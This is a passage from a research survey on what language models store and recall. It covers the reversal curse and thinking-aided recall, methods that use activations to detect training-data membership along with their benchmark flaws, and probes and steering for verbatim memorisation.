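Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. The probe can recognise a right answer when given one, but the model still has to generate it. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

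Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, reproduced a gap between memorisation and recall in small models whose entire training text they controlled. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. After pretraining, the models predicted the first token of each detail in these texts with more than 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half.

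With one biography per person, the model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which came right after the name in the text. Making the model larger and repeating each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Probes showed why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could predict a person's employer with only about 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the whole sequence of earlier details rather than from the person's name. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could predict nearly all six details at the last token of the person's name. That is also where Geva and colleagues found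 the information that later layers use to recall a fact.

The first model would probably pass an encoding test like WikiProfile's, because the test supplies the text that precedes the answer. But it could not answer an ordinary question that gives only the name. So "stored but not reached" can mean that the model never linked the fact to the subject, and in that case a better-worded question would not help.

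Large models train on more varied text, which should make this problem less common. In the same experiments, including several biographies of some people in the training data also improved answers about people who had only one. Adding question-and-answer pairs to pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with single biographies. Still, if a rare fact appears in only one wording, a model seems especially likely to be able to recite it but struggle to recall it when asked.

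### The reversal curse

A related failure depends on whether the training text puts a name before or after its description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given the description, the largest version named the right person 96.7% of the time if the training text had put the description first, but never if it had put the name first. In the latter case, the right name was no more probable than a random one from the training set.

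GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues consider this result tentative because they could not check the training data and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals.

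Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall rather than a missing association. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. But in multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine.

This doesn't show that the models had learned the association in both directions. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, the direction it has already learned, without being able to go from the club to the band. Multiple-choice questions also let a model choose whichever option fits best. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly matched the definition, models chose the replacement in 28–41% of cases. They chose the right word much more often when it was available, so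 fit alone doesn't explain their choices.

Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that the link is missing, because even a weak one should have made the right name slightly more probable. Changing how models are trained can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed facts for GLM, which was trained with a different objective, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. Many facts appear in both directions in ordinary pretraining data, which may explain why the gap for GPT-5 is much smaller than in the experiments with invented facts.

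### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had encoded but did not directly know. For facts the model had not encoded, it recovered no more than about 20%.

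Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking helps only by making answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to be right. That seems unlikely for models trained to think, because their correct answers became more consistent across the eight attempts. Correct answers became less consistent for Gemma 3, which was only instructed to reason step by step. Thinking helped much more with encoded facts than with non-encoded ones, which suggests that it helps models retrieve what they have stored. But the difference may also arise because facts a model has not encoded are harder to work out from other knowledge.

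In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking helps by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the model was benefiting from the extra computation. On the first set, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, and no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning.

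The content of the reasoning matters as well. Without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the team turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its own reasoning, without the statement that revealed the answer, the model was right again. Meaningless filler of similar length did not help in this case. Across both sets of questions, lists of such facts improved recall much more than filler of the same length.

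The facts a model generates while thinking can also be wrong. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared attempts at the same question.

Later training can change recall too. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialist subject cut its score on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or improved slightly. This suggests that the model still stored facts it could no longer recall, although the multiple-choice benchmarks ask about different things than TriviaQA does. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that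 reasoning models do not, by default, produce their best reasoning for recalling facts, but that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve it.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also improve direct recall, by raising the probability of correct answers that a model rarely gives. This only works if the model occasionally produces the right answer, so it would not help with many of the facts in *Inside-Out* that never came up in 1,000 attempts, unless thinking or some other method first made them easier to reach.

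## Can activations show that a particular text was in the training data?

A model's answers rarely show which document a stored fact came from, because most facts appear in many places. Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in the training data. This matters to writers who suspect a developer of using their work without permission, and to researchers who need to know whether a test's questions were in the training data. Wang and colleagues tested six methods on Pythia, all of which used the model's outputs, and none did better than chance. Other researchers report far higher scores, some above 0.9, for methods that use activations.

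### From loss to activations

The simplest method uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to each token. Training lowers the loss on texts in the training data, so a low loss is evidence that a text was among them. This evidence is weak because loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is. A standard software licence has a low loss in any capable model, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

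Other scores are designed to correct for how predictable the text is. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the plain loss with four of them. The zlib score divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text compresses well. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains a few words that the model gives very low probabilities. The neighbourhood score subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text. The reference score subtracts the loss of a second model, ideally one whose training data was similar but did not include the text.

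The team built a benchmark called MIMIR for this comparison. Its members come from the training set of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and its non-members from the Pile's test set. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, all five scores had an AUROC below 0.6 on every type of text except GitHub code, where the best reached 0.72.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers usually train a model only about once on each text in an enormous collection. In a separate family of models, detection improved steadily as the number of passes over the data increased. The second is that members and non-members overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members appeared in the training set, compared with 76.9% for GitHub. Conversely, when the team changed a small fraction of the tokens in a member,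 its scores often pointed to a non-member more strongly than those of real non-members did.

Activations may preserve traces of training that the loss hides. The loss is a single number computed from the activations, so the activations contain at least as much information. But they also encode the text's topic, style and vocabulary, so a classifier trained on them can use differences in those features, rather than effects of training, to distinguish texts that were in the training data from texts that were not.

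### Three methods that use activations

In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) average each layer's output over all the tokens of a text, which gives one vector per layer. They train a separate probe on each layer's vectors and report the score of the best layer. They call the probes linear, but the probes are small neural networks. For most benchmarks they used 1,000 texts from the language model's training data and 1,000 from outside it, training the probes on 80% of the texts and testing them on the other 20%. The language models were from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, both trained on the Pile.

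LUMIA's scores depend heavily on the benchmark. It scored 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members date from 2023 or later. With Pythia 12B on the least filtered version of MIMIR, it scored 0.77 for GitHub code and 0.57 to 0.60 for the other six types of text. The reference score, which needs no activations, was slightly higher than LUMIA's on MIMIR's Wikipedia text (0.578 against 0.570).

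Choosing the best layer probably inflates these figures a little. With 200 test texts in each class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of several dozen layers could score a few hundredths above 0.5 by luck. The team averaged over three repetitions, which reduces this effect.

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called memTrace. For each token in a text, memTrace records how far the residual stream moves from one layer to the next, how confident the model's prediction would be at each layer, and how widely each attention head spreads its attention. It then summarises these measurements over the whole text, using statistics such as the mean and maximum. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from these statistics to distinguish texts that were in the training data from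 texts that were not.

Makhija and colleagues tested memTrace on seven models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It scored 0.59–0.90 on MIMIR, again in the least filtered version, 0.79–0.94 on WikiMIA, and 0.91–0.99 on BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts. They report an average of 0.85, although the 42 scores in their main comparison average 0.83, and the 28 from MIMIR average 0.79. They found that the model's uncertainty about the next token fluctuated more within texts from the training data than within other texts. The middle layers were the most informative.

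In *Was My Data Used for Training?* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026), Tan, Luan and colleagues created their own members. They collected 6,000 texts each from Wikipedia, news sites and arXiv, all newer than the models they planned to test. They then fine-tuned each model for three or four passes on a random selection from each collection and used the remaining texts as non-members. They call the benchmarks dynamic and added newer texts when they tested a more recent model.

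Tan and colleagues' method, NART, cuts a text into pieces of 128 tokens and puts each piece into a prompt with an instruction to continue or analyse it. It records the model's activations at the last token in every layer. A neural network learns to map these activations to points so that pieces from the training data lie close together and far from other pieces. NART gives each new piece the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples, then labels the whole text by a vote over its pieces. Across seven models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, it scored between 0.965 and 0.999. Tan and colleagues also tried it on pretraining data, where it scored 0.92–0.97 on Pythia 12B and 0.94–0.99 on the smaller DCLM-1B.

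### When the texts themselves differ

If the members of a benchmark are older than the non-members, a classifier can separate them by date without any evidence from the model. It might pick up the names of recent events or changes in writing style. A blind baseline tests for this by classifying the texts without using the language model.

Wang and colleagues cite a blind baseline that Das, Zhang and Tramèr ran on WikiMIA. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7% of the members with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues include a similar comparison in their own results, where simple rules that ignore the model score 0.987 on WikiMIA and LUMIA scores 0.99.

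On some other benchmarks with a date split, LUMIA beats the simple rules more clearly, for example by 0.93 to 0.80 on one set of Wikipedia articles. This still isn't good evidence that it detects membership, because activations contain much more detail about a text than word counts do, so a probe should also be better at recognising the text's date. Two other results suggest that LUMIA is recognising dates on such benchmarks. Its score on WikiMIA was already 0.97 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, which can memorise very little, and barely rose for the 12-billion-parameter version. The probes also did well from about the third layer onwards, by which point a model has done little more than process the wording.

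MIMIR avoids the date problem, but its members and non-members still contain different mixtures of text. Its designers removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training set, but they could not filter the members in the same way. Wang and colleagues explain the effect with two rare documents that are near-copies of each other. Deduplication leaves only one if both land in the training set, but both survive if they land in the test set, because the designers compare test documents with the training set and not with each other. According to Wang and colleagues, Meeus and others found that word counts alone could distinguish members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.86 on some parts of MIMIR.

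LUMIA's score depends heavily on how the non-members are filtered. For biomedical papers from PubMed Central, it rose from 0.58 to at least 0.90 when the benchmark kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training set. The score from using the loss alone rose from 0.51 to 0.78. The model was the same in both tests, but the filtered non-members were less like the training data and so easier to separate from it.

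### How the three methods hold up

LUMIA's most trustworthy scores for pretraining data come from the least filtered version of MIMIR and are mostly between 0.57 and 0.60. memTrace scored much higher on the same version. On Wikipedia articles, it scored 0.89 with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, while LUMIA scored about 0.56 with a slightly larger one. Better features could explain some of this gap, but Makhija and colleagues report no blind baseline for memTrace.

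One result in the memTrace paper suggests that the method separates the two groups of texts by something other than membership. The paper applied the MIMIR labels to Meta's LLaMA 7B as well as to models trained on the Pile. Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, from sources that included full copies of Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia articles in both groups were very probably in it. The labels should therefore have been almost meaningless for LLaMA, and a real membership detector should have scored about 0.5. memTrace scored 0.90, its highest score on any part of MIMIR.

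Some evidence suggests that memTrace does not rely only on topic or date. Makhija and colleagues also tested it on altered copies of the texts, in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. For Wikipedia articles and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, memTrace labelled only 14.6% of the altered training texts as training data. A detector that relied on topic or date should have recognised most of them, because replacing a few words hardly changes either. However, replacing words also makes a text less predictable, which changes the confidence measurements that memTrace uses.

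The objection about date and topic does not apply to NART's main results. Tan and colleagues chose the members at random from a single collection, and their blind baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.53. But the members were a few thousand texts that the model had processed three or four times at the end of its training. In pretraining, a model processes billions of texts, most of them only once or a few times and often long before training ends. Even in the fine-tuning experiments, the first batch became harder to detect after more rounds of fine-tuning. For GPT-2 and news articles, the AUROC fell from 0.971 after three rounds to 0.843 after six.

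Some of these results are also hard to explain. Fine-tuning reduces the loss on the members, but the loss scored only about 0.52 on the Wikipedia texts with Llama 3 8B, while the activations of the model's first layer alone scored 0.993. A difference in how the team processed the two groups could produce this pattern, and a blind baseline on the original texts would not detect it. There is no direct evidence of such a difference, but an independent replication would be valuable.

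NART works better on some new sources of text than on others. With a classifier trained on news and arXiv papers, it scored at least 0.97 on Wikipedia, but with one trained on Wikipedia and arXiv, it scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on news. NART also needs reliable labels, which are hard to obtain when a developer keeps its training data secret. When Tan and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the training examples, the scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.95.

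The table compares the methods' scores with those of classifiers that used only the text.

| Method | Members and non-members | AUROC | AUROC from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMIA | Old and new Wikipedia articles (WikiMIA) | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| memTrace | Old and new Wikipedia articles (WikiMIA) | 0.79–0.94 | 0.987 |
| LUMIA, Pythia 12B | Training and test sets of the Pile (MIMIR), except GitHub | 0.57–0.60 | Not reported |
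| memTrace | Training and test sets of the Pile (MIMIR) | 0.59–0.90 | Not reported |
| NART, Pythia 12B | Training and test sets of the Pile, including MIMIR | 0.92–0.97 | Not reported |
| NART, fine-tuned models | Random split of new texts | 0.965–0.999 | 0.49–0.53 |

Wang and colleagues used a split of Pythia's training order, which is a much cleaner test for pretraining data. Blind baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on this split, and none of the three activation methods has a published score on it.

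### What a single exposure leaves behind

Researchers can better estimate how much there is to detect when they control the training data. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so every text was in the training data of about half the models. To decide whether a target model had trained on a text, they compared the model's loss on that text with the losses of 128 other models, some trained with the text and some without. This comparison corrects for how predictable the text is, and the random selection rules out systematic differences in date or topic between the texts a model trained on and those it didn't.

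When the models were trained on the data once, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70, with no consistent trend by model size. Repetition made detection easier. The AUROC was 0.74 for a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data and 0.62 for one trained once on all of it, even though both processed the same number of tokens. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC reached 0.80 after ten passes. Changing only the order of the training data could reverse the verdict on an individual text.

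Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of training on a document once, in a more realistic model. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the same data in the same order but replacing about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. The documents came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and the researchers chose at random which document of each pair to insert. They used the institute's released model, which had not been trained on the inserted documents, as a comparison.

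For documents inserted once and not already in the training data, the exposure raised the log probability by an average of 0.022 per token relative to the document's partner, or about a 2% rise in each token's probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it is small compared with the differences between documents. With the twin as the reference model, the AUROC was 0.767, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the method detected only 3.8% of the documents that were in the training data. Adjusting for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%.

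Training on similar texts was a major source of noise. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and the arXiv papers that the team had held out also became more probable, by 0.042 per token. The inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.023 more than that. A paper may therefore score highly because the model trained on others like it. Detectors that use activations presumably face the same problem.

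Some texts were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the method detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repetition again made detection easier. The method detected 14% of arXiv papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although these figures are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs.

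The trace of an exposure also faded, much as the trace of a new fact did in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as detectable as later ones, because the training procedure made larger adjustments to the weights early in the run. After the subsequent training that turns the model into an assistant, the average difference was still 89% as large as before.

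No outsider would have an exact twin of the model being tested. The AUROC was 0.745 with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, 0.603 with the public version of the model from before this stage of training, and between 0.52 and 0.57 with no reference model. Banaei and colleagues did not test activations, and they do not regard 0.767 as a theoretical limit. But NART scored at least 0.92 on Pythia 12B without a reference model, far above what they achieved with a near-perfect one. Until NART is tested on a clean split, a difference between the two groups of texts is the more likely explanation for its score.

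The team also used the twin to check for such differences. In one group, they had inserted the LaTeX source of each arXiv paper but taken the held-out partner's text from a PDF. The twin was trained on neither set of texts, but its probabilities still separated them with an AUROC of 0.84. Researchers who use activations could run the same check by training their classifier on the activations of a model that was trained on neither set. Any score above chance would have to come from differences between the texts.

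### False alarms when members are rare

The benchmarks contain equal numbers of members and non-members, but in a large archive, very few texts may have been in the training data. Suppose a detector flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and one text in 100 is a member. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 10 of the 109 flagged texts, or about 9%, are members.

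In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts are members, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of members the detector catches and FPR is the share of non-members it flags. Even a detector that caught every member would be right in only about half of its alarms in this example, because 1% of the many non-members is about as large a number as all the members together. On Pythia 12B, NART's default version caught 18.8% of the Pile's members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If we take that result at face value, about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

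Banaei and colleagues make the same calculation for their own method with the twin as the reference. When half the texts are members, 79% of the texts it flags are members. The figure falls to 17% when one text in 20 is a member, and to 0.8% when one in 500 is.

The results of Hayes and colleagues also depend on the share of members in their pool. Half of the texts were members, so a random selection of 1,000 would have contained about 500, compared with 713 among the 1,000 their attack ranked highest. If only one text in 100 had been a member, about 2% of the texts with such scores would have been members.

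A claim that a particular document was in the training data therefore requires a low false-alarm rate and a reasonable estimate of how common training texts are among the texts being tested. Other evidence can raise that estimate, for example if the developer is known to have copied most of the website where the document appeared.

### Why a collection is easier than a single text

A publisher may only need to show that the developer trained a model on the publisher's archive, rather than on one particular article. Researchers call this dataset inference. It is easier than testing for a single article because differences between individual documents tend to cancel out when averaged over many.

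The figures from Banaei and colleagues show how quickly this happens. The difference between an inserted document and its partner had a mean of 0.022 and a standard deviation of 0.031, so for a single pair the noise is larger than the effect. For the average of 13 pairs, the standard error is only

$$\frac{0.031}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.0086$$

The expected difference is now about 2.6 standard errors above zero. A statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect it about 80% of the time. The AUROC also rose when the team compared average scores for groups of documents, from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20.

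The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the quality of the reference model. The test needed 14 pairs with the second run on the same data and 87 with the public version from before this stage of training. Even 87 is a small number for a publisher with thousands of articles.

Averaging removes random noise but not a systematic difference between the two collections. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would have made the wrong result look more certain. A publisher therefore needs a second set of articles that resemble the first in subject, style and date but were certainly not in the training data. Unpublished articles from the same period might work, unless the publisher held them back for a reason that makes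 them different, such as poor quality.

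## Can activations show that a model is reciting memorised text?

A single exposure to a document makes its tokens only slightly more probable. But when a model recites a text, the effect of training is large, because the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right token dozens of times in a row. Researchers can confirm recitation by comparing the output with the source, so reliable examples are much easier to collect than in membership inference.

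A model may be confident because it is reciting memorised text, copying from earlier in the prompt or finishing a common phrase. The output doesn't show which of these is happening, but activations could help to tell them apart.

### A recitation probe for Pythia 1B

In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) collected 100 texts that Pythia 1B had memorised, including famous speeches, Bible passages, nursery rhymes and software licences. Slonski paired each with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorised, such as a less famous speech. This gave 10,000 labelled tokens, half of them memorised.

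Slonski then ranked the model's neurons by how well they separated the two groups, using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are a neuron's average activations on memorised and other tokens, and $SD$ is their pooled standard deviation. Slonski counted a $d$ of 1 as effective separation. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a $d$ of 1 allows 69% of tokens to be classified correctly, while 99% accuracy requires a $d$ of about 4.7. One neuron in the MLP of layer 10 reached 99% accuracy. Selecting the best of more than 100,000 MLP neurons may have inflated this figure slightly, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a clean separation across 200 texts.

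Because a single neuron may respond to other things, Slonski also trained probes on whole layers. Training these probes required far more labelled data, so Slonski used another neuron in layer 10 to label tokens in 200,000 documents of general text. This produced a million "memorised" tokens and a million others, which the probes classified with 99.9% accuracy.

That figure shows mainly that the probes could reproduce the neuron's labels. As Slonski acknowledges, they may also have relied on differences in genre, since the memorised tokens came mostly from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers. Accuracy stayed near 100% when the memorised and non-memorised texts were of the same kinds, which is better evidence that the probes detect memorisation. But Slonski does not say whether these texts were separate from the original 100 pairs.

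### What the probe responds to

Slonski chose the memorised texts by checking that the model predicted them correctly with very high confidence, not by finding them in its training data. The model was certainly trained on the Bible, but labelling an obscure text as memorised doesn't establish that the model was trained on it.

Confidence is also a poor guide to what a model learned from a particular text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a training text that contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Any competent model will confidently predict "is", but only one that has learned the number will predict the digits. Pythia-6.9B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.48, about chance, for finding the tokens whose prediction improved most when a text was included in training. A comparison of two smaller models, one with less exposure to the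 text, had an AUROC of 0.95.

Slonski tried to avoid building a detector that only measured the model's confidence. When choosing the neuron that supplied the labels, Slonski included examples of repetition, pattern matching and factual knowledge, and labelled them "not memorised". This was necessary because one number in the residual stream both separates memorised tokens from others and closely tracks the model's confidence in its next prediction (a correlation of about −0.7 at layer 13).

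A model that reproduces a training text exactly may have guessed it rather than recited it. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied passages that Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters could complete word for word. They classed a passage as guessed if its opening largely determined the rest, for example because it repeated a phrase. Classifiers trained on the models' attention patterns could distinguish guessed passages, other memorised passages and non-memorised ones, with an F1 score of at least 0.89 for each group (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). The models relied more on their lower layers for guessed passages and on their upper layers for the other memorised ones. However, guessed passages were easier to identify because repetition is part of their definition and is directly visible in attention patterns.

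Stock phrases also trigger Slonski's probe. Slonski read 1,000 sequences that the probe had flagged even though the model predicted them badly on average. In 79% of them, the model had memorised most of the text except for a few variable details, such as the company name in a web page template. Another 11% were calls to action such as "Click here to", and 7% were disclaimers. Slonski then trained a new probe whose target score fell as the model's loss rose. The average score dropped from 0.91 to 0.27 on the misclassified tokens and from 0.94 to 0.82 on correctly classified memorised tokens. But the new probe partly predicts loss, which anyone with the text and the model's probabilities can calculate directly.

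The preceding text can also produce a false signal of memorisation. Slonski put various texts before speeches the model had not memorised and measured the probe's average score, from 0 to 100, over the first 20 suitable tokens.

| Text before the unfamiliar speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
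| Five unfamiliar speeches | 44.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Five memorised speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

When five memorised speeches came before an obscure one, the layer 9 score on the obscure speech's first tokens rose from 0.2 to 52, but the model's predictions barely changed. The score usually fell back to zero after those tokens. A detector that used layer 9 could therefore flag the opening of an obscure speech in an anthology of famous ones, even though the model was not reciting it.

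### Copying competes with recitation

It was harder to hide a memorised speech from the probe. Introducing it as "a random text" or naming the wrong source made almost no difference. Putting five versions of the speech, reworded with synonyms, before the original lowered the probe's score at layer 9 from 99.8 to 50.4 and raised the model's loss on the speech from 0.15 to 0.92. Using five exact copies instead lowered the probe's score to 37.6, while the score of a separate probe for repetition rose to 100.

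In transformers, attention heads called induction heads support this kind of copying. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing the strongest induction heads from several open models greatly weakened their tendency to predict whatever had followed a repeated token.

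Slonski suggests that copying and recitation compete and that the model favours copying. This would explain why reworded versions make its predictions worse, because they supply the wrong words to copy. The fall in the memorisation score is weaker evidence. Slonski had labelled repetition as "not memorised" when selecting the neuron behind the probe's training data, which may partly explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. The rise in loss does not depend on those labels, although Slonski acknowledges that it could have a cause other than competition.

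### Do the probes work on texts and models they have not seen?

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) ran a stricter test on GPT-2 Medium, Mistral-7B and Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained a probe to distinguish several memorised texts from altered versions, then tested it on a memorised text it had not seen. For example, the altered version of the MIT software licence begins "Permission is explicitly denied" instead of "Permission is hereby granted".

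A probe might succeed at this by detecting awkward wording. To measure how much such differences matter, Rupa and Andy trained other probes to distinguish two altered versions of each text, neither of which the model had memorised. In the middle layers, these probes reached an accuracy of about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Without this comparison, researchers could have mistaken much of this accuracy for a sign of memorisation.

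The probes for memorised text were more accurate, by 0.19 on GPT-2 Medium, 0.30 on Mistral-7B and 0.35 on Pythia-70M, averaged over layers. On a fixed set of seven texts, the advantage was about the same for all four sizes of Pythia. The advantage also held for 30 texts that Rupa and Andy had found in Pythia-70M's training data, so it doesn't depend on using confident prediction as the label.

Some of the advantage still comes from wording. A Pythia-70M with random weights cannot have memorised anything, but it showed an average advantage of 0.19 on the seven texts, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. The random model's advantage was largest in the first layer and had disappeared by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 0.64 in the fourth of six layers. The later layers therefore give the best evidence that these probes detect an effect of training. The texts were mostly software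 licences and website boilerplate, so it is unclear whether the probes would work on novels or news articles.

### Can steering stop recitation?

Slonski used the probe's direction to steer the model away from recitation, replacing each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot w)^2 w$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Squaring the projection makes the change much larger for tokens with a strong signal. Slonski used a search algorithm to choose strengths for different layers that would raise the loss on memorised texts to the level of other texts while leaving the loss on those other texts unchanged.

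The intervention achieved both aims. Before it, the model predicted "nation" with near certainty in Martin Luther King's line about children who will "one day live in a nation". Afterwards, its top predictions were "house" (22%), "place" (11%) and "world" (6%), all sensible continuations. But Slonski measured side effects only by the loss on non-memorised texts, which the search had been set up to preserve, and did not test factual questions, reasoning or longer answers. A similar intervention against repetition raised the loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about three, but also raised it on ordinary text, where names and common expressions often recur.

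Slonski concludes that the probe's direction has a causal role in recitation. Rupa and Andy found little sign of a causal role when they removed their probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model kept reciting, and the average probability of each memorised token fell by only 5–11%. The results don't directly contradict each other. Slonski changed many layers and tuned the strengths of the changes to stop recitation, so the changes might work by disrupting something other than the signal the probe detects. Rupa and Andy changed only one layer, and later layers partly rebuilt the signal.

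Stopping recitation seems to be easier than finding what produces it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for small sets of connections in GPT-Neo 125M that could start, continue or block recitation. The sets that could start recitation could also continue it, but some could only continue it. Sets that blocked recitation of Wikipedia text also blocked recitation of code, emails and web pages, while those that caused it were more specific to the type of text.

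On larger models, changing the activations to reduce recitation has substantial side effects. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to decide when to intervene and a separate direction to change the activations. On Pythia-6.9B, the share of tested training passages the model reproduced fell from 89% to 7%. But its perplexity on other text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose by 50%, from 19.5 to 29.2. On Pythia-2.8B, reproduction fell from 53% to 7% and perplexity rose by 30%.

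This downside is less surprising if recitation relies on the same components as ordinary writing. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the two are entangled. According to a summary of that work in *Position* (2026), over half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on general language-modelling components.

### Do recited text and facts share machinery?

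*FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which a model reproduces the content of a training text in different words. A model can show one without the other, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, but both may depend on some of the same weights.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this by deleting parts of the weights of OLMo 2 7B. They chose the parts by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised text is very sensitive to some directions, but these differ from one text to the next, so their average curvature over many texts is close to zero. Directions that many texts rely on have a high average curvature.

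Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text to estimate the average curvature. They then rewrote each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

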